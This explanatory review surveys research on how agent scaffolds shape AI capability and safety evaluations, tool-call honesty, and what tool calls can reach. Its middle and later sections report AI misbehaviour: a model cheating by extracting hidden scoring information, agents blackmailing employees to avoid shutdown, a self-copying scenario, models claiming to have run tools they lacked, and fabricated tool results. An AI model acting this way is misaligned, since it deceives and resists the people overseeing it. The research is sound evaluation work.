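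The second prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It failed on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. Starace concludes that better models will not necessarily reduce the importance of elicitation, which is the work of finding prompts, tools and scaffolds that bring out a model's best performance.

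Starace's other two predictions were about particular scaffolds. The first was that the three roles would beat ReAct only on the harder questions. The results clearly showed this for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. The second was that planning first would help with questions that came with a document to read. It did not, but there were only 16 such questions.

Making more tool calls did not lead to more correct answers. On the harder questions, the models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt in the ReAct loop, compared with about 9 in the three-role scaffold and 6 when they planned first. When a tool call failed partway through, they reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct and more than half the time with the other two.

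### How solid the 28-point gap is

The technical fault affected 314 runs, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Anthropic's service had returned an error code that its published client software did not recognize, and the runs ended early. If these runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14.

The true gap probably lies between the two figures. Counting the faulty runs as wrong lowers the scaffold's score for an error in Anthropic's service, but dropping them may inflate the planning scaffolds' scores. Starace traced the fault to runs in which the software had already removed earlier web addresses to free space in the context. Such runs are long, and long runs are more likely on difficult questions.

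The scaffolds also gave the model different tools. In the ReAct loop, it used a web browser that it had to operate page by page. The other two scaffolds gave it a search tool and a text editor instead. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so a difference between their scores can't be due to different tools. On the harder questions, Opus's scores with the two scaffolds differ by less than 2 points, Sonnet's by 3, GPT-5.5's by 4, Gemini's by 11 and Haiku's by 26. Most of the gap for Opus disappears in this comparison, so it may have come from the search tool and not from the way the scaffold divided the work. That would still be a scaffold effect, because tools are part of a scaffold, but it would be weak evidence that a strong model needs a planner.

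The failed prediction also looks more plausible when the tools are equal. Haiku depended on the scaffold far more than Sonnet and Opus did, even if the faulty runs count as wrong. But two scaffolds are too few to settle the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-point difference shows that a leading model can still be sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering or calling a tool. Starace had planned to leave it on, but the cost was hard to predict. A model that can reason before each step may not need a separate planning stage as much, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use.

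An older result suggests that gaps this large also occur outside GAIA. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults from software projects, and hidden tests check each repair. Elicitation covers more than the choice of scaffold, so some of the 29-point difference may not have come from the surrounding software.

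### Changing the model and changing the scaffold

Guo and colleagues collected published scores for the same model in different scaffolds and for different models in the same scaffold. The table shows some of the larger differences of each kind, in percent of tasks completed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work at a command line, and WebArena tests the use of websites.

| Benchmark | New model, same scaffold | New scaffold, same model |
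|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.0 to 73.2, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 in SWE-agent | 33.6 to 53.6, from SWE-agent to PatchPilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 35.2 to 64.7, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex in Terminus 2 | 58.0 to 76.4, from Claude Code to Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| WebArena | 13.6 to 51.2, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3 Pro in BrowserGym | 19.2 to 54.6, from LM-TS to WebOperator with GPT-4o |

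Switching models and switching scaffolds can each change a score by 20 points or more. Which effect looks larger depends on how far apart the compared models and scaffolds are. With the Terminus 2 scaffold, moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex added 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench. Keeping GPT-5.3-Codex and moving to the SageAgent scaffold added another 13.7 points, which is more than that model upgrade added but less than the 29.5 points gained from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex.

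The choice of scaffold often changes a model's score a lot on that benchmark. Among 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points, and the difference was at least 10 points for 14 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got their lowest scores with their own developers' scaffolds, Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

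These are not controlled experiments, as Guo and colleagues warn. The entries can differ in prompts, spending limits and software versions as well as in scaffold. People who enter a public ranking tend to tune their scaffold to the test, and the more entries a model has, the further apart its best and worst scores will be. The WebArena results come from complete systems that may also differ in training data and the number of attempts allowed.

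Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, cites a more systematic comparison, in which Bandel and colleagues ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. Among the commercial models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of design, but any given model's scores still depended on the design.

### When a very small scaffold does as well

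The best evidence for the thin-scaffold view comes from mini-SWE-agent, the research program of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 76.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands, a much larger system with file editing and web browsing, solved 77.6% with the same model. Anthropic reported 80.9% for the model, using a scaffold it has not published.

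Scaffolds seem to have mattered more for older models on this benchmark. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 33.6% to 53.6%. The thin-scaffold view predicts the narrower range for Opus 4.5. But fewer people may have tried poor scaffolds with the newer model, and scores have less room to differ once most systems solve three-quarters of the benchmark.

Barbaste and colleagues also conclude that a minimal harness can score nearly as well as systems a thousand times its size, although the scores they compare were reported by the developers and come from different models and dates. They say the extra code mostly serves other purposes, such as safety, recovering from failures and controlling costs. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks does not measure most of this.

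Scaffolds can differ greatly in token use even when their scores are similar. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the share of tasks completed differed by no more than 8 points between scaffolds. The number of tokens used per completed task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. OpenCode, for example, tended to idle until time ran out.

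With 50 tasks, 8 points is a difference of four tasks, and all but the largest gap could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about cost than about ability. If a scaffold uses 40 times as many tokens, a fixed budget may run out before the job is finished.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) addresses a common criticism of METR's tests, that AI companies' own coding products would probably do much better than the two general-purpose scaffolds METR normally uses. One of these scaffolds is a ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, has the model propose several actions before each step, rates them and carries out only the best.

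METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between Claude Opus 4.5 run in Claude Code and in ReAct, or between GPT-5 run in Codex and in Triframe. A time horizon is the length of task an agent completes half the time. To see how much chance mattered, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the comparison. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%.

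Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work, although there was no user to reply. METR also thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could have improved the products' results moderately. A model trained for Codex might also have done better in it than GPT-5 did. METR quadrupled Claude Code's token limit, but this barely changed the result.

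In earlier checks with other models, METR had also found no major improvement from the companies' scaffolds. This suggests that METR's simple scaffolds let these models use most of their ability. But the scaffolds compared were all reasonably good, so the result does not show that a bad one would do as well.

### Extra software that helps, and extra software that hurts

Rodionov studied why a specialized scaffold still helps a strong model that already has the information it needs. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how much of each game the agent completes and how few actions it takes.

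Rodionov's general agent, built on OpenAI's Codex, came in two versions that differed in one instruction. The first version told the model to keep working until the task was complete, while the second told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. No person read these reports, and a simple program told the model to continue. The second instruction raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort.

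A scaffold built for these games did even better. It sorted the model's observations by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked, and restarted lost games itself. It supplied no rules or solutions that the general agent lacked.

| Model and reasoning effort | General scaffold, told to stop and report | Specialized scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
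| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 53.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 71.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 92.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 97.9 | 6.9 |

The specialized scaffold's advantage in points shrinks as the model gets stronger, as the thin-scaffold view predicts, but it closes a larger share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. That share was about 28% for the weakest combination and about 76% for the strongest. Someone who needs a very reliable agent could reasonably care more about that share than about the points gained.

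Part of the benefit came from a simple rule, which was to restart a game after losing it and avoid restarting otherwise. The general agent's instructions already included this rule, but when Rodionov moved the decision from the model to a short script, the agent closed between a third and three-fifths of its gap to the specialized one. The model had evidently not always applied the rule well.

The specialized scaffold scored better but also used more computation, about four and a half times as much as the general one with GPT-5.5 at high effort, by Rodionov's cost measure. Some of its advantage may therefore come from giving the model more time to work, and Rodionov could not separate this effect from that of the scaffold's design. On Terminal-Bench, the instruction to stop and report changed scores by only a point or two, sometimes downward.

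A scaffold with more features can also make a model do worse. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested agents on office-style tasks, such as finding exam dates in emails and course pages and entering them in a spreadsheet. They could add more emails and pages without changing the task. With about 128,000 tokens of material to search, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of the tasks in a ReAct loop but only 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent scaffold, which can also summarize the context and start additional agents.

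The records of the runs suggest that the drop occurred because the model started many additional agents to gather information about quizzes and assignments without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself with much of its context already full, and eventually made up some of the details. The drop amounts to only five or six of the 75 test cases at this length, so it might partly be chance.

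The same feature can also affect two models differently. A tool for saving notes raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 21.3% to 30.7%, while the score of the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 10.7% to 8.0%. Testers therefore can't correct for a scaffold by adjusting every model's score by the same number of points.

### Whether the order of the models stays the same

Scaffolds might change models' scores without changing how the models rank. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), who examined 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made exact scores harder to predict, but the ranking remained stable.

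Starace's own results seem to suggest the opposite. On the harder GAIA questions, GPT-5.5 scored highest in the ReAct loop, Claude Opus 4.7 in the three-role scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the scaffold that planned first. Opus ranks first only if the faulty runs are left out, but the order of GPT-5.5 and Gemini changes between scaffolds with or without those runs.

The two findings are compatible. In all three of Starace's scaffolds, Sonnet came fourth and Haiku last, because they were usually well behind the leaders. In a large collection of weak and strong systems, most pairs are far apart and will keep their order when the scaffold changes. A ranking from one scaffold can therefore help a buyer rule out weak models, but it is a poor guide to which of the top three is best.

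The comparison is even less reliable when each model runs in a different scaffold. Opus in the three-role scaffold beats GPT-5.5 in the ReAct loop by 7 points, but when both models run in the ReAct loop, GPT-5.5 wins by more than 20 points. On tests of safety rather than ability, Gringras (2026) found only small scaffold effects once the question format was held constant, according to Starace.

### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

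If a model completes a task in some scaffold, without help or cheating, then that model can do the task with suitable software. If it fails, a different scaffold might still have let it succeed. Let p(m, s) be the share of tasks that model m completes in scaffold s. The most the model could achieve is

P(m) = the largest p(m, s) over all permitted scaffolds

Testing a model with one scaffold, the software that surrounds it and runs its tools, measures how well the model performs with that scaffold. Another scaffold might raise the score, so apart from chance variation, the measured score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

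A scaffold can do the task itself. One that looked up the right answers in a file would let almost any model score 100%. Testers therefore have to decide what help is fair to permit, for example general tools but no solutions, within a set budget. Rodionov's specialized scaffold is a borderline case, since it contains no game rules but its author designed it for one collection of games.

Some benchmark failures have trivial causes. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that recorded their code changes too early and so submitted empty repairs. The benchmark counted these as failures, however good the actual repairs were. Adding one step to check the submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. When METR examined some of its failed runs, it similarly found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

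Hao and colleagues compared five leading scaffolds on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, all using GPT-4o, a model that is now long out of date. The best scaffold solved 147 problems. In total, 184 problems were solved by at least one scaffold, but only 52 by all five. Testing with just the best scaffold would have missed 37 problems that the same model solved with another.

The model was not the only obstacle on those 37 problems, but no system in the comparison solved all 184. Someone would have to run all five scaffolds on every problem and then recognize the correct repair. The researchers could recognize it because they had the hidden tests, which a programmer with a new fault usually lacks. Each of the other four scaffolds missed between 65 and 82 of the 184 problems, so picking one of the five at random for each problem would have solved only about 114 to 121 on average, fewer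 than always using the best one.

Luck also inflates the combined total. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good, and each has an independent 20% chance of solving a certain problem. The chance that at least one of them solves it is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

Five runs of one scaffold would also solve more problems in total than a single run, so some of the 37 extra problems may have been solved because of the additional attempts rather than any difference between scaffolds. To find out, researchers would have to run the best scaffold five times and count the problems it solved at least once. Hao and colleagues treat all 37 as problems that a better scaffold could fix, but their comparison does not establish that.

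The right number depends on what someone wants to know. A company choosing a coding tool should look at what one scaffold achieves in one attempt. Someone worried about a dangerous ability has more reason to look at the combined total, because an attacker may be able to try many times and need only one success.

Failed tests are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers have tried harder to elicit it, though no finite set of tests can rule out every scaffold. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute gives its researchers a checklist that covers finding and fixing obvious failures, making sure the model uses external tools properly, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. The researchers also record what did not work so that colleagues don't repeat it. The institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists software bugs and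 insufficient elicitation among the reasons that a pass rate can mislead.

Tuning a scaffold takes a lot of engineering time, and testers may not divide that time evenly between models. According to Starace, METR's main paper on time horizons treats its results as reasonable lower bounds. Its researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. When one model gets more tuning than another, part of the difference between their scores may come from the tuning.

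A recorded success can also be misleading if the model cheated, so a score is a lower bound on ability only when the successes are real. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden information about how some tasks would be scored, and believes that a scaffold's prompts can influence how often this happens. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

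### What training on particular tools changes

Training makes the model and the scaffold less separate than the comparisons so far have treated them, so testers can't exchange them as freely. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check results and recover from errors, which earlier scaffolds had to organize for them.

Training helps explain how a scaffold of 100 lines of code can be enough. A scaffold for an older model might have required it to run a test after every edit. A newer model may run the test unprompted because it did so in many successful training runs. A high score with a small scaffold shows that the model needs little software in use, but developers may have needed a great deal to train it.

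A model may also work best with the kind of tools it was trained with. Zeng and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 write its tool calls as code, so that only the final result entered the context. The model completed 40.0% of the tasks with their own version of this feature and 49.3% with Anthropic's. Zeng and colleagues think Anthropic's version is closer to the software used in Claude's training, but Anthropic has not published the details, and its version may just be a better tool.

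Giving every model the same scaffold may favor models whose developers trained them with similar tools. Giving each model its best scaffold avoids this problem but rewards whoever spent the most time on tuning. Using the same scaffold suits a customer who wants to switch models without changing anything else, while using the best scaffold for each suits someone asking how much each model can do.

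A model does not always perform best in its own company's scaffold. Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's general scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse in Claude Code than in several outside scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. Some scaffold improvements carry over between models. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that started with a scaffold containing only a shell tool and revised it automatically. The revised scaffold also worked for models from other families. Most of the gain came from its tools, supporting code and long-term memory, while changes to the general instructions did little by themselves.

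Developers partly decide how to divide the work between the model and the scaffold. For example, they can write the rule "run the tests after each edit" into the loop, put it in the prompt, or train the model to follow it. The tests may run and the score may be the same in all three cases. But a user can read and change a rule in the loop or the prompt, while they can't remove a trained habit by deleting a line of code, and the model may keep that habit in a different scaffold.

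## Whether a model's answers without tools predict what it does with them

Comparisons of scaffolds mostly measure capability, which is roughly what a model would succeed at if it tried, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that knows how to make a biological weapon but refuses to explain it has the capability without the propensity. The easiest way to study propensities is to question the model in a chat without tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model will behave.

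### The argument against questionnaires

In a typical safety questionnaire, the model reads a few sentences about an invented situation and picks an answer. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited collection of tests, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and follow the parents' instructions.

A psychologist's questionnaire about extraversion is only useful if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts. Safety questionnaires for models need similar evidence that answers match behavior. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, people who use them assume that a model's answers predict its behavior in a scaffold, but nobody has shown that they do.

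They illustrate the problem with two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that the AI company it works in will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training. It also reads that it could secretly copy itself to avoid this, and must say whether it will.

In the other version, the model receives the raw contents of a workspace. Colleagues arrange lunch and joke about a competitor, and there is a fire safety policy and a file on how to update the company's models. In a cheerful email, someone announces that "4.78 pro ultra omni mini" arrives tomorrow. Nobody asks the model anything or mentions copying. The model would have to infer that it is about to be replaced, and the idea of copying itself would have to arise in its own output.

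The questionnaire could overestimate how likely the agent is to do harm, because it suggests a harmful act that the agent might never have considered. It could also underestimate this, because it makes the moral issue so obvious that the model may give the approved answer.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young group the differences under four headings.

| | Answering a questionnaire | Working as an agent |
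|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short description that states the important facts | Long, mixed material from which the model has to infer them |
| Outputs | Often a choice between a few given answers | Tool calls, which can add up to actions nobody listed |
| Interaction | Usually a single reply | Many steps, with results coming back after each |
| Internal processing | No help from a scaffold | Prompts to plan and reason, and stored notes from earlier work |

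In the cited experiments on inputs, models often changed their answers when the wording changed but the meaning did not. On outputs, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions, while a similar model without tools got 3.9% and a larger one 0.8%. On interaction, a method that gradually escalates a conversation got GPT-4 to break its rules in 56% of attempts. On internal processing, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate at the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%.

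Much of this evidence concerns ability, and a model can become far better at arithmetic without becoming more willing to do harm. The attack on GPT-4 needed only a long conversation. Studies that compare chat with tool use are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, and Kumar and colleagues found the same for agents that operate a web browser. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that one such agent, based on GPT-4o, pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had rewritten the prompts, though the rewriting may account for some of that.

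Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite Lynch and colleagues, whose test agents blackmailed company employees in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. This result doesn't show that a questionnaire would have missed the problem. Showing that would require the same models' answers to questions about blackmail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and consider the question open.

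They make the same argument about safety training, much of which rewards the better of two text replies to a short prompt. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard training of this kind made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each model received 384 harmful requests as ordinary chat, then matching requests with tools available, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program marked a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by leaving out a required approval.

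The last column of this table is calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, after a refusal in chat | Unsafe call with tools, after no refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

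A model's refusal in chat partly predicts what it does with tools, since every model made fewer unsafe calls on the requests it had refused. For Llama the rate was about half as high. Qwen's refusals were almost useless as a guide, because it still made an unsafe call on about half of the requests it had refused. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

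Some of the gap may come from the wording of the paired requests, since the chat version did not mention tools and the other version named the ones to use. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that wording does not explain the whole gap. In its experiments, much of the change in refusal appeared as soon as a tool was available, before the model was told to use it.

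Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusing. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Safety reminders in the instructions also reduced unsafe calls after a chat refusal, from 25% with neutral instructions to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

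Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models would refuse a request in writing and make a forbidden tool call in the same run. They gave six commercial and open-weight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests for protected data such as patient records. Even when the models were instructed to check that each action was authorized, 219 runs, about 5%, contained both. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call.

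They counted refusals in the final message, which the model wrote after its tool calls had ended. So in some runs the model may have fetched the records and then declined to pass them on. This is still a failure if the model was not allowed to look at them, but it is less strange than doing something while refusing to do it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same order of events in open-weight models and concludes that a written refusal does not prove that the model withheld the call.

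With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Most of the difference arose because Claude often used no tools. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Evaluators who count only the absence of harm can therefore mistake a reluctance to use tools for good judgment about when to use them.

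### A large study with small scaffold effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that scaffolds often make little difference to measured safety. The study collected 62,808 responses from six models and analyzed 60,112 of them. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered both directly and in three scaffolds.

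| Arrangement | Responses scored as safe |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.9% |
| ReAct loop | 75.1% |
| A second copy of the model criticizes the answer | 75.0% |
| The model splits the question, answers the parts separately and combines them | 68.6% |

The last scaffold did worse at least partly because most questions were multiple choice, and splitting them usually removed the answer options from the parts. When Gringras restored the options in a sample of questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

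This led to a separate experiment on question format, with 4,400 responses from five models. When models answered in their own words instead of choosing an option, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose by 19.6 percentage points and the bias score by 4.8. With the format held constant, a scaffold that showed the full question to three copies of the model and combined their answers made almost no difference. With multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers were acceptable with the scaffold and 772 without it. With free answers, 837 were acceptable with it and 843 without.

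The finding that scaffolds hardly matter within one format therefore rests on the 4,400 responses, not the 62,808. More than a quarter of these answered general-knowledge or factual questions rather than safety questions. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so this difference in scoring may explain part of the gap between formats.

The averages also hide large changes in individual models. On sycophancy, the scaffold that split the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average across models hardly moved. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each combination of model and scaffold.

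The study is good evidence that putting a model in a loop does not by itself make its answers less safe, but it measured only answers to questions. The tools in the ReAct loop were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text, and only 3,517 of 14,441 runs with usable records contained a tool call. No model could delete a file or open a patient's record. The results are therefore consistent with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's claim that answers are a poor guide to actions.

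### Asking a model to predict its own behavior

Some questionnaires ask a model what it would do, which assumes that it can predict its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this assumption on nine sets of behavior, including cheating on tasks and breaking company policy while using tools. They measured how often each model showed a behavior under different conditions, then compared this with the model's predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the behavior perfectly, and 0 that they did not track it at all.

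When models predicted their own behavior from a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior about as well (0.28). Other models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with a model's behavior, and the average measured behavior of other models had a correlation of 0.53. A tester could therefore have predicted a model's behavior better from how other models behaved than by asking the model.

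Models also predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The newest models in the study were better than older ones at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying their own tendencies. The comparison is harder on models in tasks with tools, because they saw only the starting situation and had to predict how a long run would go.

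Asking a model whether it needs a tool can also change whether it calls one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), asking this before letting models solve a problem changed whether they called a tool in up to nearly half of cases.

### False reports about tools

Models can be wrong even about which tools they have. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, required Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that always returned an unusable result, such as a garbled bank balance. An honest reply would report that the result was unusable. They also looked for replies like "I am not able to access account balances", which are false because the model had a tool described as doing that.

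False excuses of this kind were rare. The published rates imply about 12 in 688 replies with neutral instructions, and one in 688 with instructions typical of a business product. But the model had just used the tool when it wrote these replies, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model denies having a tool before calling it.

Models' claims to have used tools they did not have have drawn more attention. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool to do so. In one conversation, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that one cause might be the removal of the model's earlier reasoning from the context between turns. A model asked how it got a number would then have no record of how it did so, and could only make up a plausible explanation.

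Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured a similar problem in 13 models, most of them now old. Some models reported a tool's result even though no call had run. The share of runs where this happened ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small open-weight model. These are low estimates, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a model acting as judge found.

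The scaffold was partly responsible because it let the model keep writing after a tool call. A model asked about the weather in Mumbai could write the call and then a final answer with an invented temperature. The parser gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without making the call. Gurram examined 469 runs from commercial models in which no tool call was made, and this happened in 462 of them. Software that stops the model at the end of each call, as OpenAI advises for its gpt-oss models, prevents this error.

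Scoring only the answer can miss problems with the tool calls. When Gurram checked only whether answers contained words from a reference text, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4%. When the check also covered which calls had run, their arguments and what they returned, the same runs scored 5.6%.

Newer models have trouble when a tool runs but returns bad data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four models. DeepSeek-V4 ended 5.5% of its runs with a confident wrong answer, compared with 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The figure came from real data, but the agent failed to notice that rows were missing.

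How a tool failure appears to the model strongly affects whether it replies honestly. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave a dishonest reply under the business-style instructions when the tool result had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of replies were dishonest, mostly because the model presented the unusable value as an answer or made one up.

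Better instructions make models more honest about tool failures. Sethi and colleagues added a sentence requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports a similar drop across six models. The models falsely reported success after a tool failure in 22.8% of replies at first, 9.3% when told to be open about failures, and 0.8% when required to cite evidence in a structured format.

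### Why the log is better evidence than the model's account

A tool call, a real result and an invented result are all text in the model's context. If a model writes "I ran the tests and they passed" without running any tests, that sentence can influence its later output much as a real test report would.

The scaffold can log each call it runs, including the tool, the arguments, the time and the result. If the log has no entry for the tests, the scaffold did not run them, however detailed the model's account is. The log has to be stored where the model can't access it, because a model with a shell tool could otherwise edit it.

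Software can also compare the model's answer with the log. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether the main values in an answer appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. Together with a stronger model that watched the run and gave advice, it reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. Such a check would not have caught the $32,000, because that was the correct sum of the rows the tool had returned.

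A log shows what ran, but not whether it had the intended effect. For example, a call to OpenAI's sample send_email function would be logged as successful even though the function sends nothing.

The model is in an even weaker position because it can't inspect the source of a result. Suppose a weather service returns a temperature of 20 in one run, and a researcher types the same characters by hand in another. If the scaffold puts both inside the same markers, the two contexts are identical token for token. The model computes its probabilities from the context alone, so they are identical too, and a more capable model couldn't tell the two runs apart either.

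A model may have clues that a person is relaying its tool results. The person might make a typing error, summarize a page in a chatty tone or leave out the usual technical details, and the scaffold might add times that reveal a long delay. The label on the message is also a clue, but it shows only what the scaffold reports about the sender. A model can sometimes check the content of a result, for example by rereading a file after a tool reports having changed it, but this helps only if the second result is genuine. Because the model sees only what it is sent, asking it afterwards whether a person helped with its test can't replace a record kept by the testers.

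## What a tool call can reach, and how much autonomy agents are given

The effect of a tool call depends on the files, networks and accounts it can reach, and on the limits that other software enforces. Deleting a folder is harmless if the folder is a copy on a test machine, but serious if it holds the only copy of a company's financial records. A log can show that a command ran without showing how much damage or good it did.

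### One command in four set-ups

Suppose a company has a program that reads a list of invoices and pays them through its bank's online service. A user asks a model to pay the June invoices, of which there are 40, worth $61,000 in total. In this invented example, the model writes the same command in four different set-ups:

```
python pay_invoices.py june.csv
```

| Set-up | What the command can reach | What happens |
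|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | Nothing | The command appears on the user's screen |
| Sandbox without a network connection | A copy of the company's files | The program reads the list, fails to contact the bank and reports an error |
| Sandbox with test credentials | The copied files and a test version of the bank's service | The test service records 40 payments, but no money moves |
| The company's own computer with live credentials | The real files and the real account | The bank pays out $61,000 |

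Credentials are passwords or keys that let a program use an account. In the second set-up, the payments fail because the sandbox has no network connection, so the failure doesn't show that the model is bad at paying invoices. In the third set-up, the program may report "40 payments sent", as it would with live credentials.

A mistake also has different consequences with test and live credentials. If the model runs the command again because the first result was slow to arrive, the test service records another 40 payments. With live credentials, the company may pay all its suppliers twice. Limits set by the bank can stop some mistakes. If the list gives a $900 invoice as $9,000, a bank that enforces a limit of $5,000 per payment will refuse it, regardless of what the model wrote or the user approved. The same limit would not catch the error if the list said $990.

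A tool call can often reach far more than the task requires. A shell command normally runs with the permissions of the account that started the scaffold. If a finance manager starts the agent on her own computer, its commands may be able to read her email and change suppliers' bank details, even though a list of the agent's tools would show only a shell.

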